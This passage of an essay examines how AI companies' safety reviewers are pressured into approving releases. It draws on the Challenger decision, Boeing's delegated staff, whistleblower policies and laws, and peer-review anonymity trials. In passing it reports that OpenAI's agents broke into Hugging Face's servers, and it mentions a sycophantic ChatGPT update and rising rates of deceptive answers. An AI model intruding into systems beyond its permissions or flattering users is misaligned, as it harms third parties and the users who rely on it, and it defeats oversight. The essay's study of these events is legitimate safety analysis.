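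Reopening only refusals releases 16 additional dangerous models and only four additional safe ones. Reopening every decision removes the bias towards release but produces more mistakes in total, because most first decisions were right and so random reversals mostly overturn correct decisions. Treating approvals and refusals alike therefore helps only if the company also stops reopening decisions without new evidence.

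Real reviewers differ in how easily they yield. If half of them never yield and the other half have a 20% chance of yielding to each request, five rounds reverse 34% of refusals. If each request wears reviewers down, raising their chance of yielding from 10% to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, five rounds reverse 68%. Asch's experiments give some support to the first assumption, since a quarter of his subjects never yielded. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that people who have yielded once do so more readily afterwards, which would support the second.

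If the launch team appeals to a superior, a reviewer who could refuse a product manager may find it harder to refuse the executive who sets her pay, especially if that executive has already heard the team's side. When the launch date is fixed, refusal becomes more disruptive each week. The deadline can also leave no time for the test that would settle the question, so the reviewer has to defend her doubts without being able to resolve them.

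Managers can also ask the reviewer to prove that the model is dangerous, when the company's rule was that someone must show it is safe. Suppose the rule allows release only if the chance of serious harm is below 5%, and she estimates it at 30%. She should hold the model, but if she must be 95% sure of harm to stop the launch, she has to allow the release. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for every estimate between 5% and 95%, so the change matters most when the evidence is weak.

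### Commitment to an earlier choice

The person who hears an appeal may have chosen the launch date or promised the product to customers. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw studied a similar situation in 1976 by asking 240 business students to divide a company's research money between two divisions. Some students chose which division got the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then read how the division had performed and decided how much of another $20 million to give it. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while no other group averaged as much as $10 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment.

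Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that the bad news in such experiments was ambiguous, so investing more could be a reasonable bet. One disappointing year doesn't prove that a division will fail, nor does one bad test prove that a model is beyond repair. But ambiguity alone can't explain why students responsible for the first choice invested more than other students who read the same results.

In a 1997 study that followed 132 Californian banks for nine years, Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. The new managers may have judged the loans more clearly, or they may have wanted to blame their predecessors for the losses. Either way, people who hadn't made the original commitment were more willing to admit that it had failed, which is a reason to send an appeal to someone who had no part in setting the launch date.

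### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and the forecast was far colder. Thiokol reversed its advice later that evening. A joint leaked after lift-off, the shuttle broke apart and all seven people on board died.

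The reversal happened during a teleconference. NASA managers challenged the engineers' data, and George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's Allan McDonald later told the Presidential Commission on the accident that NASA had asked for a reassessment and more data. Thiokol's managers and engineers in Utah left the call for what was supposed to be a five-minute discussion, but it took about half an hour. When they returned, they said the evidence on temperature was "inconclusive" and they therefore recommended launching.

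The engineer Roger Boisjoly described that half hour in an account for the Online Ethics Center. He and a colleague made their case again and got only cold stares from the managers, so Boisjoly felt helpless and stopped arguing. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. He then told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and the engineers had no vote. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night felt obliged to prove it wasn't ready.

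In defence of NASA's managers, Stanley Reinartz told the Presidential Commission that Hardy had clearly said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. By this account, NASA asked hard questions and was ready to accept a no. But Hardy's promise meant the launch could go ahead only if Thiokol changed its mind, and Thiokol had a large contract with NASA.

The engineers' evidence was also weaker than many retellings suggest. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Thiokol had used the same data to support earlier launches, and hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F. The statistician Edward Tufte argued that a fuller chart might have changed the decision, because O-rings had been damaged on every launch below about 65°F but not on most warmer launches. Boisjoly and three colleagues replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have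 every flight's temperature that evening. In 1989 Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley calculated from data available before the launch that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%.

Thiokol treated the uncertainty in the charts as the reason to launch. If "inconclusive" was a fair description of them, the sensible response was to postpone the launch and get the missing temperatures. OpenAI reasoned this way when it slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out a critical danger.

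The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book on the decision. Shuttle O-rings first showed damage in 1981, though the design allowed for none. Engineers studied the damage, judged that a backup ring would hold, and saw the next flights return safely. Each flight with damage made further damage seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In her view, the managers at the teleconference followed NASA's usual rules, which required solid data to stop a launch, and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

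Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that this account attributes the decision to launch to culture rather than power. Managers overruled engineers who were trying to stop the launch, and the engineers had no authority to override them. Boisjoly's testimony supports Perrow's explanation of that night's events, but Vaughan better explains why the shuttle was still flying with damaged O-rings five years after the first warning.

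An AI company could drift in the way Vaughan describes without anyone applying pressure. Suppose it accepts any new model whose rate of deceptive answers is at most 10% above the previous model's. After five releases the rate can be 61% higher than at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), though no single increase looked alarming. Comparing each model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor would reveal the drift.

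### Boeing's delegated safety staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees make safety decisions on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to judge its aircraft independently, so their position resembles that of a safety reviewer inside an AI company. The arrangement came under scrutiny after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX discusses a survey of Boeing's delegated staff, which the company conducted in November 2016 while the aircraft was going through certification. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of the employees the FAA questioned between May and July 2021 raised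 conflicts of interest and a lack of independence.

That percentage is imprecise because the FAA interviewed only 32 of about 1,400 delegated staff (Aviación al Día, 2021), so it represents 11 people who had voiced concerns. Even if the FAA picked the 32 at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. Boeing's surveys reached far more people. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports a 60% response rate in 2019, compared with the usual 30–40% for such surveys, but Boeing didn't release the full results.

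None of these figures measures how often pressure changed a decision. An engineer may feel pressed and still refuse, or give way without noticing any pressure. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about potential undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for violations that included pressure on delegated staff.

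Pressure can also reach the regulator. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the House report found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's majority staff wrote that report, and leading Republicans on the committee did not endorse it. Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record of the 20 years before 2018. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers throughout that period, and the Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%. Delegation is therefore compatible with very safe flying, but many things made flying safer, and an average over all aircraft is weak evidence of how staff approved one particular design.

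### Statements by AI companies' staff

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

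People who resigned earlier made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2024 that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, as Lawfare recounts. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). His letter was also about crises beyond AI, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic reviews models.

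These statements describe hurry, scarce resources and general pressure, but not a reviewer who refused a release and then gave way after repeated requests. People who resign publicly are also a poor sample, because satisfied colleagues have no reason to write an essay and dissatisfied ones may stay quiet to keep their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left, but said he couldn't speak for all their reasons. A source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) instead described that summer's executive departures as the overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

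The broadest recent account is Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026). More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

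Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one former employee, but they were anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many expressed each fear. They were also predicting what executives would do. Either company could provide much better evidence by publishing how many refusals its reviewers issued in a year, how many of those were reopened, and how many ended in release.

### Separate safety teams and integrated ones

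A safety reviewer's ability to keep saying no depends partly on who manages her. In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which works on catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

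As Constantin explains, both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In the original article, Constantin objected that no single team still saw the whole picture. Jain may see it, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone below her has the time and the duty to assess all the risks together.

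OpenAI has a serious case for integration. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Zeff, who reported the memo in WIRED, also quotes Chen arguing that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

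A reviewer who first sees a model a week before launch can do little except approve or refuse it. Someone who works with the developers can ask for different training data or a stronger safeguard months earlier, when the change is easy to make and nobody has to lose an argument. She also understands the system better, so she is less likely to refuse it because of a misunderstanding. But a separate team can also be too weak to matter. Leike's team was separate and still didn't get enough computing power.

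Integrated staff, however, share the developers' managers and often their goals, and a shared goal made the students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conform more. An executive responsible for both research progress and safety can settle a conflict between the two before the chief executive or board hears of it. Reporting to research is still better than reporting to the head of a product, who usually has a launch date to meet.

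Boeing's later changes suggest that staff can work beside developers without answering to them. The Air Current reports that Boeing restructured the management of its delegated staff, which an expert panel found had reduced opportunities for interference. The panel also found that managers could still influence pay. An AI company could place most of its safety staff with the developers and keep a small group outside to write the formal risk opinion. The head of that group would set its members' pay and report to the board's safety committee. Members would not review models they had helped to build. This arrangement would cost more because the company would need scarce specialists in both places. The outside group would also still depend on developers to tell it about problems early.

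### When to reopen a decision

A company can allow reviewers to correct mistakes without letting colleagues wear them down. Anyone who wants to reopen a decision, whether it was a rejection or an approval, should have to name in writing the new evidence or the error in the old reasoning.

| Reason given | Does it reopen the decision? |
|---|---|
| "The test used the wrong model version. Here are the corrected results." | Yes |
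| "We added a filter that blocks 95% of the attacks you found." | Yes, but only for the risks the filter affects |
| "A red-teamer found a new attack after you approved the model." | Yes |
| "Customers expect the model on Thursday." | No, although an executive may weigh it as a reason to accept the risk |
| "Could you take another look?" | No |

A launch team could get round this rule by repeating a test until it produced a good result, so it should submit every run since the last decision, including the bad ones. A secretary outside the launch team can log each request, who made it and how it ended. Requests made in a corridor won't be logged, so reviewers need permission to answer them with "please send the form".

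If the reviewer still refuses after seeing the new evidence, the launch team may appeal once. The appeal should go to someone who has no launch target and didn't set the date, such as a member of OpenAI's board safety committee or of Anthropic's trust. That person should get both sides' written arguments at the same time. A small company with nobody suitable could name an outside adviser before testing begins.

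An executive may still decide to release the model, because accepting a risk is a management decision. But the executive should sign a statement that gives the reason, leaves the reviewer's conclusion unchanged and names the events that would lead the company to withdraw the model. Everyone who receives the decision should also receive the reviewer's dissent. At Thiokol, managers replaced the engineers' recommendation with its opposite and sent NASA a signed approval. The top officials who gave final permission to launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it. The Presidential Commission criticised a management structure that let safety problems "bypass key Shuttle managers".

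These rules slow down corrections as well as pressure. When a reviewer is wrong, the paperwork can delay a useful product for days. The company can limit the delay by setting a deadline for each answer, such as two working days, and keeping the existing decision in force until then. When a released model is causing harm, a safety officer should be able to withdraw it at once and complete the form later.

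### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA's current rules for space flight projects contain much of this procedure. After a discussion, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. Formal dissent is for decisions that she thinks are against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review.

The two sides then write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that gets a notice. The manager who decides must answer in writing, and the answer becomes part of the project's record. A dissenter who isn't satisfied can appeal as far as the head of NASA. Engineering and safety officials also have their own chains of authority, separate from the project manager's. NASA strengthened these after the shuttle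 Columbia broke up in 2003. Investigators of that accident found that, once again, engineers worried about damage to the wing had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

In 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, openly overruled its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, who had advised against flying the shuttle Discovery that July because foam could break off its fuel tank. Griffin explained publicly that more delay would put later flights under greater schedule pressure. Scolese and O'Connor wrote their objections on the flight-readiness document but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly, since even a flight with a one-in-50 chance of disaster would probably return safely.

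An AI company that copied the process would face several problems. Writing a joint document takes time from people who are already busy before a launch, and agreeing on the facts can put more pressure on the dissenter. If staff file dissents over minor matters, managers may stop reading them carefully. Executives may also start treating a signed overruling as routine. Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people at NASA when they signed their objections. A contractor hoping for another six months of work would be taking a much greater personal risk.

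## Anonymity and protection from retaliation

NASA's chief engineer could risk signing a dissent, but a contracted rater or a junior safety reviewer may speak up only if nobody can trace the words to her. A company can hide her name, and a law can forbid her employer to punish her. The best measurements of the effects of anonymity come from academic peer review. The evidence on AI companies consists of published policies, new statutes and several disputed dismissals.

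### Who knows the name

A reviewer can be anonymous to some people and not to others, and each kind of anonymity removes a different pressure.

| Name hidden from | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues on the panel | Deference to senior members, fear of souring a working relationship | A manager who sees the names can still punish her |
| Managers | Fear for pay, promotion or the next contract | Colleagues who know her view can still shun her |
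| The developer, if she works for an outside evaluator | Fear that the developer will ask for someone friendlier | The developer can still drop the whole organisation |
| The public | Fear of online abuse and of future employers | Everyone inside the company knows who she is |

None of these stops informational influence, and Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous students still copied some of the group's errors.

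When a report is confidential rather than anonymous, someone knows who made it and promises not to tell. That person can ask the reporter questions, judge her expertise and notice if her manager suddenly lowers her performance rating. But a court order or a careless email can still reveal her name. An anonymous reporter doesn't depend on a promise, but nobody can watch for retaliation against her without knowing who she is.

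### The UAI trial

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested the first kind of anonymity at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), where reviewers judge research papers, not the safety of models. The reviewers first wrote their reviews separately, then discussed each paper in a typed forum, usually in groups of three or four. The researchers randomly divided the 701 submissions and the reviewers into two halves. Reviewers in one half could see who their fellow reviewers were, and those in the other couldn't. After withdrawals, 632 papers remained, with 289 reviewers in each half.

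To measure the influence of seniority, the researchers took the 484 papers that had both senior reviewers (professors and professional researchers) and junior ones (students and postdocs). They looked up which reviewer had originally given the highest score to each accepted paper and the lowest score to each rejected one.

| Outcome | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision closest to senior reviewers only | 40% | 50% |
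| Decision closest to junior reviewers only | 29% | 25% |
| Posts per reviewer and paper, senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Posts per reviewer and paper, junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Papers accepted | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Average politeness of posts, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.71 |

In the remaining cases, senior and junior reviewers tied. So with names visible, about ten more papers in every hundred went the way a senior reviewer had initially wanted. If hiding names had no effect, a difference in influence this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This is only suggestive evidence, because the trial also tested participation and politeness, and one of three tests can easily show a difference like this by chance. The half with visible names also had slightly more senior reviewers (63% of its review assignments, against 60%), which may explain a small part of the gap.

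The trial shows that reviewers' names had influence beyond the arguments people typed. Rastogi and colleagues call the seniors' extra influence "undue", but the trial can't establish that, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance and senior reviewers may have been right more often.

Junior reviewers wrote about as much under their own names as without them. Senior reviewers wrote more when their names were hidden, perhaps because a professor risks more by being wrong in front of colleagues. A survey at the end also did not show that anonymity made people feel freer. Reviewers with hidden names rated their comfort in stating an opinion at 3.85 out of 5, and those with visible names rated theirs at 4.10, but the difference could easily be due to chance and fewer than a quarter of reviewers replied. Respondents still ranked feeling safe to express an opinion as the most important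 factor in setting the policy and politeness as the least important, and they leaned slightly towards hiding names.

Two details limit what a release committee can learn from this trial. The "meta-reviewers" who oversaw each discussion saw everyone's name in both halves, so the trial tested hiding names from colleagues but not from a boss. Some respondents also recalled that well-known researchers had, on other occasions, revealed who they were in anonymous discussions to get their way. A head of research could do the same in a release review by mentioning the last three launches she approved. A secretary who passes on the comments can remove such remarks.

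### Signed and unsigned reviews

Medical journals have tested the effect of telling the people under review who their reviewer is, which is closer to a safety reviewer's situation with a launch team. In a 1999 randomised trial at the BMJ, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues found no significant difference in review quality or recommendations between reviewers who were named to authors and those who stayed anonymous. But 35% of those asked to be named declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

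In a 2000 trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues found that signed reviews were better and more courteous, took longer to write, and were more likely to recommend publication. Only reviewers who had agreed to sign took part, so the trial left out the people who most feared signing. If safety reviewers behave the same way, signing would make their reports more careful and their verdicts more lenient. To keep the care without the leniency, a company could give the reviewers' names only to a board committee.

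### What a missing name costs

Anonymity hides a reviewer's expertise, and readers need to know whether "this protocol would work" comes from a virologist or from someone who has only read about viruses. A label such as "more than five years in virology", checked by the secretary, restores most of that information without identifying the reviewer if the panel has several virologists. Anonymity also prevents anyone from praising a careful reviewer or correcting one who didn't read the logs. Fixed pseudonyms would let a board see over several launches whose warnings proved sound, but colleagues would in time recognise the writing style, as one of the UAI respondents feared.

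The more serious problem with anonymous reports of misconduct is that they can be hard to follow up. A note reading "someone removed failed tests from the Tuesday summary" may be true but useless if the investigator can't ask which tests. It may also have been written maliciously, and the person accused has a fair claim to see the evidence.

### When only four people knew

Like a written review, a report of misconduct can give its author away by its details.

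Suppose a product manager has nine failed runs cut from a model's test summary. Four people know about it: the manager, the tester who ran them, the engineer who stored the logs and the analyst who wrote the summary. The tester reports it through a hotline open to 2,000 employees. Once the manager hears the detail, the 2,000 shrink to four, and she knows that she didn't report herself. If the tester had already objected in a meeting, the manager might think her four times as likely to have reported it as either of the others. The probability she assigns to the tester is then

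4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 67%

which is quite enough for a cold shoulder. It also leaves a one-in-three chance that the manager freezes out the engineer or the analyst for something they didn't do.

The person who receives the report can reduce the danger by first asking the tester who else knows. He can then request the complete test logs for several recent launches, so that the failed runs turn up in what looks like an ordinary audit. This works only if the company carries out such audits at random. Otherwise the audit reveals to the manager that someone has complained.

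Another device is the information escrow, which Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described in 2012. A third party holds each report unopened until a second person reports the same thing, so nobody has to go first. In a small group, however, this can leave many reports unopened. If each of three witnesses independently has a 30% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, but the chance that at least two do is 22%. Escrow would have to double each person's chance of reporting, to 60%, to raise the chance of two reports to 65%. Because a report may wait a long time for a match, escrow suits a pattern of bullying better than a dangerous model that is about to launch.

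### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic has published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It works as follows.

1. Someone who suspects a breach files a report through a hotline, with or without a name. According to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Anthropic uses the outside service NAVEX for anonymous reports.
2. The reporter can choose among several recipients. The usual one is the Responsible Scaling Officer.
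3. The recipient can send questions through the service, and the reporter can answer them without giving a name.
4. The board receives a report on such cases every quarter.
5. Anthropic forbids retaliation, and its definition includes ostracism as well as formal penalties.

The third step solves much of the follow-up problem. The fifth is unusual and sensible, since disapproval from colleagues was enough to sway many of Asch's subjects. It is also the hardest to enforce, because investigators cannot easily prove why people stopped inviting someone to meetings.

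An informal conversation doesn't trigger an investigation under the policy, but most people would start with one, by asking a manager or posting in a chat channel. An employee could believe she had reported a problem when she hadn't filed a formal report. Managers could prevent this by asking at the end of the conversation whether she wants to file one.

Most of the possible recipients are senior managers. A complaint about a release may go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helped approve that release. Letting reporters choose another recipient helps only if they trust one. A member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better default for complaints about releases.

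The scope is also narrow. AIWI stresses that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. If an employee believed that Anthropic was wrong to narrow its automated-research threshold in July 2026, they would have no noncompliance to report, because the change broke no rule. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but describes only the noncompliance channel as anonymous.

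AIWI interprets the policy as open to research partners and evaluation organisations, although Anthropic wrote it specifically for employees and board members. An evaluator who finds a problem shouldn't have to rely on that interpretation, and a sentence in their contract could settle whether the policy applies to them.

Except for OpenAI, other developers have published less. OpenAI released its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024 and runs an anonymous hotline. Its policy is broader than Anthropic's because it covers breaches of law and of company rules generally. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can check a published policy for gaps like those above, and workers can read it, ideally on a computer their employer doesn't own, before deciding whether to trust it.

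### Contracts that forbid criticism

A hotline is of little use to people who have signed away the right to complain. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage, OpenAI released most former employees from the terms. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

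In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and asked companies for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

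Such agreements bias what the public hears, because people who leave satisfied can speak freely while critics stay silent or are penalized for speaking. A series of friendly public farewells is therefore poor evidence that a company listens to its reviewers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face that July, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact in its investigation of the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".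 Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The researchers dispute that the policies were clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was developing its rules for the investigation "in real time". Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. By his account, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had already asked IT staff to remove her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email in it. She told the executive within minutes.

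OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But even a justified dismissal can silence colleagues, because they can't tell whether it was justified. Korbak and colleagues write that if last month's normal conduct is now a firing offence, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

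A hotline would not have helped these three, because their work required them to deal with outsiders under their own names. They say they lacked a written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, and they asked OpenAI to write one. A company could also have someone outside management, such as a member of the board's safety committee, review the dismissal of any safety employee before it takes effect. This would delay some deserved dismissals by a few days, but it would make the stated reasons for other dismissals easier to believe.

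Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, who now heads an AI safety think tank, has sued the company. He alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that these included concerns about discriminatory bias. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like hers was retaliation.

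### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI safety reviewer's complaint is often that a legal product is dangerous.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers that took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers in two tiers, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes. The law protects all employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. It protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The institute finds the boundary of that group ambiguous, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as "quite narrow".

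The danger must also meet a threshold, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The testers who thought ChatGPT's sycophantic April 2025 update felt off would probably fall outside this catastrophic-risk tier even if they had foreseen hundreds of injuries, because a sycophantic model harms people in separate conversations rather than in a single incident.

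Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. It does not list newspapers or evaluators such as METR.

SB 53 has strengths within these limits. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must update the reporter every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are accused of wrongdoing. Anthropic's quarterly board reports are therefore no longer purely voluntary.

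The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider range of people, including self-employed contractors, volunteers, and staff of subcontractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The employer has to prove that any penalty had nothing to do with the report, and someone who reported anonymously keeps the protection if her name comes out later. She may go to the press if official channels fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, so a worker has to connect her concern to a duty in the Act. It is uncertain how much the directive helps an American developer's employees in San Francisco.

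A bill in Congress would fill the American gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and 22 groups have backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical terms that would also cover contractors. Neither version had become law by August.

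| Rule | Danger that breaks no law | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, all employees | Not protected | Not covered |
| SB 53, covered employees | Protected if catastrophic | Not covered |
| EU directive | Generally not protected | Covered |
| Proposed US defence-bill amendment | Protected if substantial and specific | Covered |

Developers reasonably worry that, under broad protection, an employee may honestly misjudge a danger and disclose details that help attackers or competitors. Allowing the most sensitive disclosures only to regulators addresses much of this worry, provided the regulator employs someone who can understand them.

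### Raters and the GlobalLogic complaints

Contractors do much of the rating and some of the red-teaming, so SB 53 leaves a large gap by not covering them. An earlier California AI bill, SB 1047, covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Layoffs at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied raters for Google's AI products, show how exposed such workers are. WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 of them had lost their jobs the month before, amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers who organise. One alleged that he had lost his job for raising pay transparency, the other for speaking up for himself and his colleagues. At the time, the board had not ruled on either complaint and had too few members to decide cases. Layoffs on that scale must also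 have included many people who had never protested.

Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions. That may be correct in law, but it leaves a rater with no obvious place to complain, because Google doesn't employ her and her employer wants to keep Google as a client. These complaints were not about the safety of a model. A rater who thinks a guideline hides dangerous answers is in an even weaker position, since labour law protects talk about pay far more clearly than talk about a chatbot.

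A developer could close part of this gap without waiting for Congress by opening its own hotline to every contractor's staff, in the languages they work in, and requiring contractors to give a written reason whenever they remove someone who has used it. To check compliance without exposing anyone, the hotline operator could compare its confidential list of named reporters with the contractor's list of departures and tell the developer only how many names appear on both. If 5% of all raters lost their work in a quarter, the developer would expect two or three of 50 reporters to have lost theirs. If ten had, it should find out why.

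## Testing whether reviewers are independent

Reviewers may still write what their managers hope to read after a company introduces sealed ballots, a decision log and a hotline. To check whether these safeguards work, an auditor can start with the records they produce. Pressure leaves patterns in those records, but other causes can leave similar ones, and it usually takes an experiment to tell them apart. No such experiment on the people who review AI models seems to have been published, so most of the evidence below comes from scientific peer review.

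### Five warning signs

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between sealed and public judgments | Reviewers state a lower risk in the meeting than on their ballots | They learned something in between |
| Direction of changes after discussion | Nearly all changes favour release | The developers fixed a problem after the first ballot |
| Agreement beyond what the evidence explains | Reviewers who met agree far more than reviewers who worked apart | Those who met shared facts that the others lacked |
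| Refusals reversed without new evidence | Reviewers reverse refusals more often than approvals | Someone presented the evidence in a meeting and nobody logged it |
| Confidential survey | Many staff report pressure | They count fair criticism as pressure |

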